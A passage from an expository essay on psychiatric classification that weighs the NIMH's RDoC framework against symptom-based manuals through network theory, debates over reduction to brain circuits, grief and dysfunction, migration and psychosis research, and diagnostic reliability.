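If the man later decides that he lost his job because the factory was failing, the same processes could help him recover. Kirmayer and Crafa offer these as possible mechanisms but do not estimate how much each contributes. RDoC already covers some of them, since attention is one of its constructs. Others depend on what people say to one another, and Kirmayer and Crafa point out that ethnography and research on narratives have no obvious place in the RDoC matrix.

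### Symptoms that cause one another

In *Brain disorders? Precisely* (Science, 2015), Insel and Cuthbert predicted that new diagnostic tests would lead psychiatrists to redefine mental disorders as "brain circuit disorders". *Brain disorders?* (Borsboom, Cramer and Kalis, 2019) gave the most detailed argument that this cannot work. It starts from network theory, which holds that the symptoms of a mental disorder cause one another. In the usual medical model, one hidden cause produces all the symptoms, as a brain tumour may cause headaches, fatigue and blurred vision. Network theory does not require such a cause. *A network theory of mental disorders* (Jones, Heeren and McNally, 2017) explains that symptoms are then parts of a disorder, not its effects.

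*Perceived Causal Networks* gives an example in which poor sleep causes loss of pleasure, which causes feelings of worthlessness, which in turn disturb sleep. In a version with made-up numbers, which leaves out the last link for now, 200 of 1,000 people sleep badly. Half of the bad sleepers lose pleasure, compared with 10% of the good sleepers. Half of the people who have lost pleasure feel worthless, compared with 5% of everyone else. Sleep has no direct effect on worthlessness, and the three symptoms have no common cause.

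In this population, 100 of the 200 bad sleepers and 80 of the 800 good sleepers lose pleasure. Among the bad sleepers, 55 feel worthless (50 who have lost pleasure and 5 who have not), or 27.5%. Among the good sleepers, 76 do, or 9.5%. Bad sleepers are therefore more likely to feel worthless, although no illness causes both symptoms. Fifty people have all three symptoms, while only about five would if the symptoms were unrelated. A psychiatrist who met those 50 people might well suspect a single disease.

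A single disease could, however, produce exactly the same numbers. Suppose that 180 people have a hidden illness that always takes away pleasure, and that nobody else loses it. Half of the 180 feel worthless and 100 of them sleep badly. Among the other 820 people, 5% feel worthless and 100 sleep badly, for unrelated reasons. Every count matches the first story. The two stories differ only in what would happen if someone treated a symptom, for example with a perfect treatment for poor sleep:

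| Symptom | People before treatment | After treatment, if symptoms cause one another | After treatment, if a hidden illness causes them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor sleep | 200 | 0 | 0 |
| Loss of pleasure | 180 | 100 | 180 |
| Feelings of worthlessness | 131 | 95 | 131 |

Correlations between symptoms therefore cannot establish network theory, though experiments that change one symptom at a time could support it. In *Networks, intentionality and multiple realizability*, Eronen and Bringmann (2019) similarly object that network researchers' statistical models are not causal models, and that it is unclear how much researchers can learn about causes from them.

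When the last link is restored, feeling worthless disturbs sleep and the symptoms form a loop. A stressful event might start the loop, which could then sustain itself after the stress has passed. Borsboom and colleagues hold that having a disorder means being stuck in such a state.

### From content to the case against reduction

If a disorder has no common cause, researchers will never find one in the brain. In psychiatry's most famous success, doctors traced general paralysis, a severe mental and physical decline, to the bacterium that causes syphilis, which a microbiologist can identify without knowing anything about the patient's behaviour. Borsboom and colleagues hold that a mental disorder is reduced to biology only if biologists could likewise identify it in biological terms alone. Finding brain activity that accompanies depression is not enough, because some brain activity presumably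 accompanies every mental state. The activity may also be a result of the illness, since months of poor sleep and little food affect the brain.

The absence of a common cause does not rule out reduction. Each symptom could be a brain state and each link between symptoms a neural mechanism, which would make depression a brain disorder with many parts. Borsboom and colleagues accept that something like this may be true of some links. For example, insomnia leads to fatigue, and loss of appetite leads to weight loss, whatever the patient thinks about them.

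They argue that other links depend on content. Someone who fears contamination washes his hands rather than bingeing on food because washing removes germs. Kalis and Borsboom (2020), in *Folk psychology as a causal language*, imagine a man who believes he is Napoleon and should collect taxes. He goes out, tries to take people's money and gets into trouble with the law. If he had believed the air outside was poisonous, he would probably have stayed home and become isolated. Both beliefs are delusions, but they lead to different problems because they are about different things.

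The link between loss of pleasure and feelings of worthlessness may also depend on what the person has stopped enjoying. A mother who no longer enjoys her children may conclude that she is a bad mother, but she might have concluded nothing about herself if she had stopped enjoying crosswords.

Borsboom and colleagues think that if two people both believe the CIA is spying on them, their brains very likely encode the belief differently. If so, no single brain state corresponds to the belief in everyone who holds it. A neuroscientist would have to learn what a patient believes before finding the brain state that encodes it. Biology alone would then be unable to identify the symptom or the links that depend on it.

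Some links run outside the body. A gambler's habit leads to debt because of how slot machines work, and a scan of the gambler would not show the machine's odds. Borsboom and colleagues conclude that mental disorders are not brain disorders if network theory is broadly correct. They still want biological research, but with different targets. For instance, geneticists could look for variants that strengthen the link between insomnia and fatigue instead of variants associated with depression as a whole.

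### Is this an argument against RDoC?

In a commentary published with the article, Hur and colleagues replied that Borsboom and colleagues had confused biological research with extreme biological reduction. The reply is right about most research and about the modest version of RDoC, since looking for a mechanism does not commit a scientist to reduction. The same point applies to Parnas's charge against Cuthbert. But Borsboom and colleagues were criticizing a view that some researchers did hold. In their 2015 article, Insel and Cuthbert expected future treatments to concentrate on "tuning these circuits".

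Jurjako and Malatesti's *In what sense are mental disorders brain disorders?* defends even that slogan. They interpret the slogan as a proposal to replace the vague everyday concept of mental disorder with a more exact and useful one, a kind of replacement that the philosopher Rudolf Carnap called explication. Carnap's example was "fish". The everyday word might include whales, but zoologists adopted a narrower concept that excludes them, because it supports more generalizations. Psychiatrists might likewise redefine mental disorders as dysfunctions of brain networks if this helped them find better treatments.

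Jurjako and Malatesti illustrate the approach with antisocial behaviour. Researchers would begin in clinics and prisons with people who behave very aggressively, then use genetic, cognitive, psychological and environmental measures to sort them into groups that predict more about their members. Because behaviour determines whom they study, the researchers never have to identify the condition from biology alone, so the standard that Borsboom and colleagues set for reduction does not apply.

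This reading avoids the charge of reductionism, but a redefinition has to prove useful, and Insel and Cuthbert's is not clearly more exact than the concept it would replace. They describe brain disorders as "syndromes of disrupted neural, cognitive, and behavioral systems". It is hard to think of a mental disorder that this description would exclude, whereas the zoologists' concept was useful partly because it excluded whales. The new wording might still have administrative benefits. Jurjako and Malatesti cite psychiatrists who complain that the ICD's tenth edition lists Alzheimer's disease under neurology and the dementia it causes under mental disorders.

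### Does content do any causal work?

Eronen and Bringmann sympathize with the conclusion of Borsboom and colleagues but doubt that the argument supports it. A reductionist can agree that psychiatrists need to talk about beliefs and still hold that only brain states are causes. Eronen and Bringmann compare such talk to Ptolemy's astronomy, which usefully predicted the movements of the planets for centuries even though it wrongly placed the Earth at the centre of the universe. To show that a symptom's content is a cause, an experimenter would have to change what the symptom is about, keep everything else fixed and observe a change in another symptom.

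Ordinary life offers rough versions of this experiment. A woman who fears that she has cancer calms down when her doctor phones to say that the laboratory mixed up two samples. The same call in a language she does not speak would not calm her, so the meaning of the words matters. Kalis and Borsboom point to therapies that work on fears and obsessions, and suggest that cognitive behavioural theory may explain the results of its therapies better than biological theories explain the results of any biological treatment. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a course of therapy changes much more than the content of a belief, including the patient's hopes and daily habits.

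Even the phone call does not settle whether beliefs can be causes, since the doctor's words also changed the woman's brain. Kalis and Borsboom respond that this objection relies on a mistaken view of causation. In their view, to say that A causes B is to say how B would change if someone changed A, and this can be true of things that have no single physical form. For example, a large gift of money may make someone happy whether it arrives as cash or as a bank transfer. On this view, beliefs can be causes just as brain states can.

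Borsboom and colleagues rely on everyday psychology, which explains people's actions by their beliefs and desires, and treat its explanations as descriptions of reality. In *Reformulating the network theory of mental disorders*, Oude Maatman (2020) argues that this robs network theory of its power to predict and explain. If a researcher claims that dwelling on one's failings causes sadness, and then finds patients who dwell on them without becoming sad, she can always keep her claim by attributing to those patients another belief that she did not measure, perhaps that failure builds character.

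Kalis and Borsboom reply that everyday psychology has standards for telling when a claim about someone's mind is wrong. If Jenny strokes spiders, says she loves them and shows no anxiety near them, she is not afraid of spiders, whatever anyone has said about her. Psychologists can also check people's reports against their behaviour and other people's assessments. This is a good answer for simple fears, which have obvious signs, but it is less convincing for a belief such as "I am worthless", which a person may hide behind a successful career.

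In his rejoinder, Oude Maatman offers another account of content. On this account, when people say that a man believes the outside air is poisonous, they attribute to him a brain state that he acquired partly by learning language, including associations such as the one between poison and death. The "content" of the belief is only the most efficient way to say which pattern of behaviour to expect from him. Both this account and Kalis and Borsboom's predict that the man will stay indoors, so observations of this kind cannot decide between them. Oude Maatman therefore calls the claim that beliefs are irreducible an "empirical gamble" that no lower-level theory will predict behaviour better.

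He is right that successful predictions do not prove irreducibility. But the dispute matters less to clinicians than to philosophers, because on Oude Maatman's account too, clinicians learn which brain state the man has by finding out what he believes, at least until some other measure can replace asking him.

### Which premise carries the argument?

The title of the 2019 article emphasises networks, but its argument hardly depends on them. Eronen and Bringmann note that philosophers were arguing from mental content, and from the variety of physical forms it can take, long before anyone drew a network of symptoms. Even if a hidden illness had taken away the mother's pleasure in her children, her conclusion that she is a bad mother would still depend on what she had stopped enjoying.

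Even if content is a cause, the argument still depends on the premise that people who share a belief do not share a brain state that identifies it. If every human brain encoded the belief "I am worthless" in the same way, a scanner could in principle detect it, and biologists could study the links that depend on it.

Eronen and Bringmann also reply that a fear of heights might be one brain state in John and another in Mary, and biology could explain each case separately. Physicists regard temperature as reducible even though it takes a different form in a solid, a gas and a plasma. This reply is strong if the question is whether biology can explain John's fear, but a classification also has to put John and Mary in the same group. If their brain states have nothing in common, the reason for grouping them is that both fear heights.

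A defender of RDoC could say that the two states probably have something in common, such as a strong response in the circuits for threat. Knowing this may be all a psychiatrist needs to choose a drug, but a therapist who treats phobias by gradual exposure would also have to know whether the patient fears heights or spiders. Leaving out the content of a symptom loses even more in the case of worthlessness, because very little of that symptom remains without it.

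This crucial premise also has the least direct evidence. Borsboom and colleagues infer it from general facts about the brain, such as its plasticity and the way it spreads information over many cells, rather than from comparisons between patients with the same delusion. Researchers could test it by training a model on brain scans from one group of patients, then checking whether it can identify the belief "I am worthless" from other people's scans without using anything those people said. If it could, the premise would be false for that belief.

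### Grief, depression and dysfunction

Even a scanner that could read beliefs might not show whether a person is ill. Imagine two women who have felt miserable for three weeks. Both sleep badly, eat little, cannot concentrate and enjoy nothing, and their brain scans show the same activity in the same circuits. The husband of one has just died, while nothing bad has happened to the other. Most people would say that the first woman is grieving and would worry that the second is ill. They would base that judgment on the death, which neither scan shows.

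Symptom lists have the same difficulty. The fourth edition of the DSM ruled out a diagnosis of major depression in the first two months after a bereavement unless the patient was severely impaired or had certain symptoms, including suicidal thoughts and a morbid preoccupation with worthlessness. The fifth edition dropped this rule in 2013 and left the decision to clinicians' judgement. Both women could now receive the diagnosis. The old rule took account of circumstances and also of content, because grieving people usually miss the person who died and do not despise themselves.

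Jerome Wakefield, an American scholar of social work and philosophy, has proposed the best-known account of what makes a condition a disorder. He defines a disorder as a harmful dysfunction. Harm depends on social values, but dysfunction is meant to be a matter of fact, in which a mental mechanism fails to do what it evolved to do. If sadness evolved as a response to loss, the widow's mechanism is working and the other woman's may have failed.

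The factual half of this definition already refers to the world outside the brain. A smoke alarm sounds the same in a fire as in a false alarm, so an electrician who measures only the current in a ringing alarm cannot tell whether there is a fire. He could, however, test whether the alarm rings in clean air. Researchers could likewise measure how a circuit responds across many situations, and might find that the second woman's circuits react strongly to trivial setbacks. That would be evidence of a dysfunction, but to recognize it the researchers would need to know what had happened to her each time.

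Kirmayer and Crafa doubt that the factual half can be judged on facts alone. They distinguish three meanings of "normal": common in a population, adaptive in a given environment, and expected in a given society. Deep sadness three weeks after a husband's death is normal in the first and third senses, and perhaps in the second. After two years the answers may differ, because societies vary in how long they expect a widow to mourn, and evolution does not fix how long grief should last. Kirmayer and Crafa agree with critics who argue that people use their brains to adapt to particular societies, so judging whether a mental function has failed usually involves social expectations. Borsboom and colleagues similarly argue, in discussing compulsive handwashing, that an amount considered excessive in a rich Western country might be sensible during an Ebola outbreak.

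Some failures, such as memory loss in dementia, would be failures in nearly any society, so these criticisms do not reduce dysfunction to a matter of opinion. But the criticisms make Wakefield's account hardest to apply in the cases where psychiatrists most need help, such as prolonged grief and shyness.

Wakefield applied his account to RDoC in 2014, using a distinction that Jurjako and Malatesti also use. A category has construct validity if it separates one condition from another, for instance by its causes and its course. It has conceptual validity if the condition it picks out is a disorder rather than a normal variation. Psychopathy could be a well-defined set of personality traits without being a disorder, or a disorder whose current definition groups very different people together. Wakefield argued that RDoC has no test of conceptual validity. Jurjako and Malatesti agree, but they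 do not consider this a weakness, because they see RDoC as a research project and the definition of disorder as a problem for philosophers.

That defence works for a laboratory that studies how circuits for loss vary among people. It works less well for the plan to improve future diagnostic manuals, because a manual needs criteria for who is ill. Morris and colleagues expect that a better understanding of the dimensions will let researchers set cut-off points that help to predict a patient's prognosis or response to treatment. Such cut-offs would be useful, since a high score that predicted years of misery would be a good reason to offer the widow help. But a response to treatment does not show that someone has a disorder, since an epidural relieves the pain of labour even though childbirth is not a disease.

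The philosopher Anneli Jefferson, whom Jurjako and Malatesti cite, suggests a way to keep the term "brain disorder" without expecting a scan to show whether someone has one. A brain state can count as dysfunctional because of its effects on a person's mental or social life. If the second woman's despair has no basis in her circumstances and is ruining her life, a psychiatrist could say that the circuits producing it are not working properly. The psychiatrist would base this claim about her brain partly on facts about her life, including that nobody had died.

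## What is missed when development and social context come second?

The psychiatrist who compared the widow with the other unhappy woman had to know what had happened to each in the past few weeks. With some patients, a psychiatrist may need to know about the past twenty years, or about how their society treats them. RDoC's designers have long said that development and the environment matter. Their critics reply that both were added to a framework already built around circuits.

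### The same disorder from different histories

Developmental psychopathology studies how mental disorders begin and change as people grow up, and compares this with ordinary development. One of its main findings, called equifinality, is that different histories can lead to the same disorder. One teenager may become depressed after years of neglect, while another has a secure home but a family history of depression. *Strengthening through adversity* credits Dante Cicchetti, a pioneer of the field, with emphasizing these different pathways.

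The same early risk can also lead to different disorders or to none, which researchers call multifinality. For example, *Irritability as a Transdiagnostic Construct Across Childhood and Adolescence* cites a meta-analysis of 98 longitudinal studies in which irritability before the age of five had a small but significant association with later disorders, both "internalizing" ones such as anxiety and depression and "externalizing" ones such as conduct disorder. *Modeling the normal:abnormal spectrum of early childhood internalizing behaviors* notes that many children with early signs of risk do not later have poor outcomes.

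Both findings are a problem for any classification that relies on a person's present state. This includes most of the DSM, although a few of its diagnoses, such as post-traumatic stress disorder, require a past event. It also includes any classification based on a single measurement of an adult's circuits.

### One dopamine reading, three histories

People with schizophrenia produce more dopamine, on average, in the striatum, a structure deep in the brain. Researchers measure this by injecting a radioactive form of the substance from which the brain makes dopamine, then using a PET scanner to track how fast the striatum uses it. They have found raised readings in people with very different pasts.

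People born without a small piece of chromosome 22 have a higher risk of psychosis. In *Striatal dopaminergic alterations in individuals with copy number variants*, striatal dopamine function in 21 people with this deletion averaged 1.44 standard deviations above that of 26 healthy controls. People with an extra copy of the same piece, who have a reduced risk, had lower dopamine function than the controls. Egerton, Valmaggia and colleagues (2016) studied 67 young adults in *Adversity in childhood linked to elevated striatal dopamine function in adulthood* and linked raised dopamine function to a difficult childhood. Egerton, Howes and colleagues (2017) examined migration in a two-country study, *Elevated Striatal Dopamine Function in Immigrants and Their Children*. In the British half, 32 immigrants and children of immigrants averaged about half a standard deviation higher than 44 people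 whose families had lived in Britain for at least three generations.

Three adults could have the same high reading even though one was born with the deletion, another was beaten as a child, and the third moved to Europe at twelve and never fit in with his classmates. A clinician who saw only the reading could not tell them apart, yet they may need different help. The first should have his heart checked, because the deletion often causes heart defects. The second may need treatment for the effects of the violence, and the third may still be living with the isolation that harmed him.

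The example is simpler than the evidence, which consists of differences between group averages. A very high reading would make the deletion more likely, and a genetic test would confirm it or rule it out. RDoC's defenders can add that they never recommended relying on one measurement. The shared reading would also be useful if the same drug helped all three adults. A reading might even distinguish patients who share a diagnosis. According to *Genetic risk for treatment resistant schizophrenia*, healthy volunteers with a higher genetic risk for schizophrenia in general tended to produce more dopamine, but those with a higher risk for the treatment-resistant form tended to produce less. However, the clinician could best distinguish the man who was beaten from the man who migrated by asking them about their lives.

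### How RDoC treated the environment

Kirmayer and Crafa acknowledge that RDoC's designers described development and environment as further dimensions of the framework. They object that nobody worked these dimensions out in as much detail as the neurobiological ones. The 2010 proposal listed family and social context among its columns, but the matrix that the expert workshops filled in had no column for either.

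When RDoC's designers did discuss the environment, Kirmayer and Crafa write, they mostly meant physical circumstances or discrete events, such as childhood trauma, that affect a person's biology. This works for an assault or a flood, which happens on a particular day, but not for a young man whose accent marks him as a foreigner and who has looked for work for three years. No single rejection did him much harm, so a list of events in his life might contain nothing worth recording. An ethnographer, who studies people by spending long periods in their communities, could describe his situation. Kirmayer and Crafa suspect that RDoC has no place for such work partly because its findings are hard to tie to circuits, and partly because of a deeper doubt that research on subjective experience is scientifically useful.

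Kirmayer and Crafa also argue that what a circuit does may depend on the social setting. Researchers have associated the hormone oxytocin with trust and bonding between partners. They cite evidence that it may instead make people more sensitive to social cues. If so, the same dose could make someone more trusting among friends and warier among hostile strangers. A researcher who tested people only in friendly company would then misunderstand what the hormone does.

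Kirmayer and Crafa extend the point to RDoC's practice of studying one circuit across many diagnoses, which they say assumes that the circuit has much the same function in all the patients. Illness may put neural systems into states that never occur in healthy people, and people in difficult social positions may have to use their brains differently to cope. Being scanned is also a social situation, and someone with autism or schizophrenia may react unusually to the laboratory itself. Researchers could mistake that reaction for a difference in the circuit they meant to study.

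These are mostly possibilities, and Kirmayer and Crafa do not estimate how often they occur. Researchers can also investigate them with the usual tools, by scanning the same people in different social situations. The argument therefore undermines the practice of inferring a circuit's function from experiments in one setting, but not circuit research itself.

### Psychosis among migrants

The largest body of evidence that social context matters to severe mental illness concerns psychosis in migrants and ethnic minorities. In *Migration and psychosis*, Selten, van der Ven and Termorshuizen (2019) pooled studies of new cases from Europe, Israel, Canada and Australia. Migrants and their children developed non-affective psychosis (schizophrenia and related disorders, excluding psychosis in mood disorders) at 2.13 times the rate of the rest of the population. In Europe, the relative rate was 1.88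 for people whose families had moved from another European country and 2.94 for those whose families came from outside Europe. Black migrants and their children had the highest relative risk, 4.19. Selten and colleagues estimate that the lifetime risk of psychosis is perhaps 3–6% for migrants to Europe from other continents, compared with 1–2% for Europeans.

Several facts count against the alternative explanation that people prone to psychosis are more likely to emigrate. Rates in the Caribbean and Surinam are ordinary, so migrants from there do not bring a high rate with them. Their children, who never migrated, have a risk similar to their parents'. Almost all Ethiopian Jews moved to Israel, which left little room for selection, but they developed psychosis at about three times the usual rate there. In Israel and Canada, migrants as a whole had a risk only about 20% above that of other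 residents, a difference that could be due to chance. Selten and colleagues suggest this is because Canada admits unusually healthy migrants, and because most Jews who moved to Israel went from being outsiders to belonging to the majority.

Poverty explains only part of the excess. Adjusting for socioeconomic status in eight studies lowered the relative risk of any psychotic disorder from 1.72 to 1.56. Some publication bias is also likely, since the overall relative risk fell from 2.10 to 1.92 when Selten and colleagues left out the least precise studies and one with an extreme result.

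Jongsma, Gayer-Anderson and colleagues (2021), in *Social disadvantage, linguistic distance, ethnic minority status and first-episode psychosis*, looked for what lies behind the pattern. They recruited 1,130 people with a first episode of psychosis and 1,497 people without psychosis in five European countries and Brazil. They then calculated how much higher the odds of psychosis were for ethnic minorities than for the white majority, taking more and more differences between the groups into account:

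| Differences taken into account | Odds ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.03 | 1.69–2.43 |
| Age, sex, father's age, cannabis use, childhood trauma, psychosis in a parent | 1.61 | 1.31–1.98 |
| The above and social disadvantage | 1.52 | 1.22–1.89 |
| The above and linguistic distance | 1.22 | 0.95–1.57 |

Their measure of social disadvantage covered the parents' occupation, the person's education, and whether the person had ever had a long-term relationship or lived away from their parents. "Linguistic distance" meant having a different first language from the majority or speaking the majority language less than fluently. With all of these in the analysis, the remaining excess was small enough to be due to chance, though the confidence interval still includes odds more than 50% higher.

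This does not prove that disadvantage causes psychosis, because a slowly developing illness can itself make a young man leave school early and stay single. Jongsma and colleagues acknowledge this and call for studies that follow people over time. In their study, people who reported more discrimination had higher odds of psychosis, but the link disappeared once the analysis included the other measures. If discrimination harms people partly by keeping them out of good schools and jobs, an analysis that holds education and occupation constant will hide some of its effect.

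The age at which people migrate also matters, which links the social evidence to the developmental evidence. In *Migration and risk of schizophrenia and bipolar disorder*, Robinson, Ploner and colleagues (2023) used Swedish national registers to compare more than 5,000 people with schizophrenia with matched controls. Boys who moved to Sweden at about 14 later had four times the rate of schizophrenia found in people of Swedish ancestry, and girls who moved at about 10 had 2.5 times the rate. People who arrived after the age of 20 had a lower rate than those of Swedish ancestry, perhaps because healthy adults are more likely to migrate. First-generation migrants had bipolar disorder at only 0.4 times the Swedish rate. A researcher who recorded migration only as present or absent would average a large increase in schizophrenia risk among people who moved young with a decrease among those who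 moved as adults.

Diagnostic habits may explain some of the contrast between the two disorders. Among people with bipolar disorder, 11% of those from Africa had also received a schizophrenia diagnosis, compared with 2% of those with Swedish ancestry. Robinson and colleagues list misdiagnosis as one possible reason. *Understanding the causal effect of migration on psychosis risk* (Della Rocca and Kirkbride, July 2026) still presents selection and social causes as competing hypotheses. The evidence favours social causes, most clearly in the Ethiopian case, but it has not identified which features of a migrant's life raise the risk of psychosis.

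### What developmental research has added to RDoC

Many developmental researchers would rather extend RDoC than abandon it. Ostlund, Myruski and colleagues (2021), in *The centrality of temperament to the research domain criteria (RDoC)*, agree that the framework undervalues development. They propose adding a subsection on "life span considerations", based on research into temperament, the differences in emotion and reactivity that appear in infancy. Somers, Ho and colleagues (2023), in *Integrating Biobehavioral and Environmental Components of Developmental Psychopathology via Interpersonal Dynamics*, would extend it by studying how caregivers and children respond to each other. *The Danish High Risk and Resilience Study* enrolled 520 seven-year-olds, many of whom had a parent with schizophrenia or bipolar disorder. Its design follows RDoC but treats development and environment as integral.

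RDoC's leaders have moved in the same direction. Morris and colleagues give development and environment equal standing, count culture and the social determinants of health as part of the environment, and admit that RDoC gave less emphasis to mechanisms outside behavioural neuroscience. But the new topics they recommend are inflammation, gut microbes and the effects of a mother's stress and nutrition on her unborn child. These are all ways the environment affects the body, so Kirmayer and Crafa's complaint still applies.

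Morris and colleagues' best developmental example concerns attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). In *Heterogeneity in development of aspects of working memory*, Karalunas, Gustafsson and colleagues (2017) tracked changes in children's ability to hold information in mind. The faster a child's visual-spatial working memory improved, the more likely the symptoms were to go away. Changes in the ability to stop a response or wait for a reward were not linked to whether symptoms went away. A single test could not have revealed this, because the prediction depended on the rate of change.

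Earlier and later findings only partly fit this result. In *Are changes in ADHD course reflected in differences in IQ*, people who had recovered from ADHD by 18 had no better working memory than those who had not, but they were better at holding back responses, which is almost the opposite pattern. In *Neurocognitive Predictors of ADHD Outcome*, better working memory did predict milder symptoms six years later, but the cognitive measures explained only 3.0–5.6% of the differences in outcome. ADHD may also contribute to poorer working memory. *The Etiological and Predictive Association Between ADHD and Cognitive Performance* reports that childhood ADHD predicted poorer working memory later, possibly because inattentive children have more trouble taking in information as tasks become harder.

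Research on temper loss makes a stronger case for dimensions. Nearly all small children have tantrums, so a clinician must decide when they become a warning sign. *The Utility of Research Domain Criteria in Diagnosis and Management* (Hakak-Zargar, Tamrakar and colleagues, 2022), a review of RDoC's clinical uses, describes a study in which a graded measure of temper loss predicted later mood and disruptive disorders better than DSM-5 criteria did. Risk was elevated by as much as 67% even at levels that current criteria treat as normal. The study, *Clinical Implications of a Dimensional Approach* (2015), concludes that researchers still have to work out how clinicians should use such scores. This gap is serious because many children outgrow their irritability, and a low threshold would label them as patients.

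The ADHD and temper-loss results show that good developmental research can be done within RDoC, but circuits contributed little to them. The researchers got these results by measuring behaviour and abilities as matters of degree and by following children for years, which they could have done without assuming that disorders begin in circuits.

### If exclusion acts through dopamine

Circuits may still explain how social conditions cause illness. According to the social defeat hypothesis, which Selten and colleagues favour, long-term exclusion from the majority makes a person's dopamine system overreact to stress, and this raises the risk of psychosis. Rodents that lose fights show a similar change in their dopamine system.

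The Canadian half of the study by Egerton and colleagues tested part of this idea. The researchers scanned 56 people twice, once during a simple control task and once while they did arithmetic adjusted to make them fail and heard critical comments on their performance. Immigrants and their children released about three-quarters of a standard deviation more dopamine under stress than other Canadians. This held whether participants were healthy, at high risk or ill, so psychosis alone does not explain the difference.

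The rest of the chain is less secure. The difference came mainly from people who had migrated themselves in Canada, but from migrants' children in Britain. The clear difference in Canada is also odd because migrants there, as a whole, have little or no excess psychosis. The hypothesis predicts raised dopamine production in other excluded groups, including autistic adults, but *Striatal dopamine synthesis capacity in autism spectrum disorder* reports no such increase and no connection with loneliness. As a better test, Selten and colleagues propose scanning young migrants soon after arrival and again three to five years later to check whether their dopamine production rises more than that of young people born in the country.

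If exclusion did lead to psychosis through the dopamine system, the critics and the circuit researchers would both be partly right. Circuit researchers would have found a step between exclusion and psychosis, and perhaps a point at which a drug could interrupt the process. The critics would have shown that the process starts outside the brain. Kirmayer and Crafa accept that culture affects the brain, but note that its institutions and practices remain in the social world. A drug that calmed the dopamine system might protect one boy who arrived in Sweden at 14, but it would not change the conditions that the next boy would face. This result would count against the strong version of RDoC, which looks for the disorder and its treatment in the circuit, but would fit the modest version well.

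It would not follow that psychiatrists should classify patients by social cause. Oncologists classify a lung tumour mainly by its cells, whether or not the patient smoked, while public health officials campaign against smoking. Psychiatrists could similarly use a dopamine measure to choose a drug while governments tried to reduce exclusion. This division works only if patients with the same circuit state need the same treatment whatever their history. A trial could test this by giving the same drug to patients with the same dopamine reading but different histories and comparing their outcomes.

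## Why do clinicians still work with symptom categories?

Psychiatrists use symptom categories to tell patients what is wrong, start treatment and fill in insurance forms. How well a classification serves such purposes is called its clinical utility. Psychiatrists still rely on these categories because they have no test for depression or schizophrenia comparable to the laboratory tests in oncology, which let doctors examine a tumour's cells and choose a drug that trials have shown works against them.

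In his contribution to *The six most essential questions in psychiatric diagnosis*, Michael First, a psychiatrist at Columbia University, welcomed RDoC as a fresh start for research but not as a diagnostic system. He expected it could take decades to learn whether RDoC helps clinicians predict the course of an illness or the response to treatment.

### What a diagnosis does

| Task | What a symptom category contributes | Could a circuit measure do it today? |
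|---|---|---|
| Telling the patient and colleagues what is wrong | A name that other clinicians recognize | No. Clinicians have no shared names for circuit conditions |
| Choosing a treatment | A link to trials in people with the same diagnosis | Not in routine care, though there are early results in depression |
| Predicting the course | A link to follow-up studies of people with the same diagnosis | Not reliably for an individual |
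| Insurance and access to care | A code that the insurer or health service accepts | No. The codes stand for diagnoses |
| Disability and legal decisions | A recognized condition, to set beside evidence of what the person can do | No. A scan does not show whether someone can hold a job or understood what he was doing |
| Drug approval | A definition of the patients who may receive the drug | Not yet, but a regulator could accept one that trials supported |

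Some of the reasons are more institutional than scientific. Rief, Hofmann and colleagues (2023), in *Do We Need a Novel Framework for Classifying Psychopathology?*, explain that in most countries a particular diagnosis entitles a person to particular services, such as a course of psychotherapy. The World Health Organization's 194 member states also use the ICD for health statistics and want each edition to remain comparable with the last. Rief and colleagues conclude that no one could realistically replace the ICD's whole mental disorders chapter soon. These reasons explain why the categories persist, but they are not evidence that the categories are good. Insurers could likewise base payment on circuit scores, but that would not help psychiatrists decide which drug to prescribe.

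Allen Frances, who led the work on the DSM's fourth edition, admitted in the same discussion that the manual did none of its jobs perfectly. It was too detailed for clinicians, not detailed enough for researchers and too imprecise for the courts. He defended it as a common language, which five separate manuals could not provide.

### What clinicians say about the manuals

In *The WPA-WHO Global Survey of Psychiatrists' Attitudes Towards Mental Disorders Classification*, 4,887 psychiatrists in 44 countries named communication between clinicians and guidance on treatment as the most important purposes of a classification. They overwhelmingly preferred a system with no more than 100 categories. In *Psychologists' perspectives on the diagnostic classification of mental disorders*, only 60% of 2,155 psychologists from 23 countries routinely used a formal classification system.

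First and colleagues (2018), in *Do mental health professionals use diagnostic classifications the way we think they do?*, surveyed 1,764 clinicians in 92 countries. Respondents rated diagnostic manuals most useful for assigning a diagnosis, communicating with colleagues and teaching, and least useful for choosing treatment and predicting the course of illness. The most common use was administration or billing, with 68.1% saying they often or routinely used the manuals for this. Only 57.4% said they often or routinely went through the criteria systematically to see whether a patient met them. All the respondents belonged to a network that helps the World Health Organization test the ICD, so they may well care more about classification than most clinicians do.

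Clinicians rated the newest edition, ICD-11, more favorably. In *The Italian ICD-11 field trial* (Luciano, Sampogna and colleagues, 2020), 14 clinicians interviewed 100 patients with psychotic symptoms and rated the guidelines after each interview. They judged the guidelines quite or extremely useful for choosing a treatment in 76.3% of ratings and for assessing prognosis in 75.3%. However, they had just been trained on these guidelines and had no alternative to compare them with, and nobody checked whether the patients did better as a result.

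Volpe (2017) notes in *The development of the ICD-11 chapter on mental disorders* that the new guidelines usually omit strict thresholds for the number and duration of symptoms and leave room for clinical judgement. This is closer to how experienced clinicians work, since they tend to compare a patient with a mental picture of a typical case and look up the criteria only for unfamiliar disorders.

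### How often two clinicians agree

Researchers measure the reliability of a diagnosis with a statistic called kappa. It corrects for the agreement that two clinicians would reach by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Suppose two clinicians each diagnose depression in 50 of the same 100 patients. They would agree on about 50 patients by chance. If they actually agree on 80, kappa is (0.80 − 0.50) ÷ (1 − 0.50), or 0.60. Now suppose each diagnoses a rarer disorder in 10 patients, and they agree on 88 of the 100. They would agree on about 82 by chance, because both rule out the disorder in most patients, so kappa is only 0.33 despite the higher raw agreement.

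The field trials for the DSM's fifth edition were a demanding test. At eleven academic centres, two clinicians interviewed the same patient on separate occasions, using their usual methods (*DSM-5 Field Trials in the United States and Canada, Part II*). An editorial, *The Initial Field Trials of DSM-5*, reported good kappas for schizophrenia, bipolar disorder and schizoaffective disorder, which psychiatrists had long struggled to tell apart. For major depressive disorder, the kappa was 0.28, according to *Regier and Sartorius* on the teaching site Psychology Rocks. If each clinician diagnosed depression in 30 of 100 patients, a kappa of 0.28 would mean that they agreed on only about 15 of those 30.

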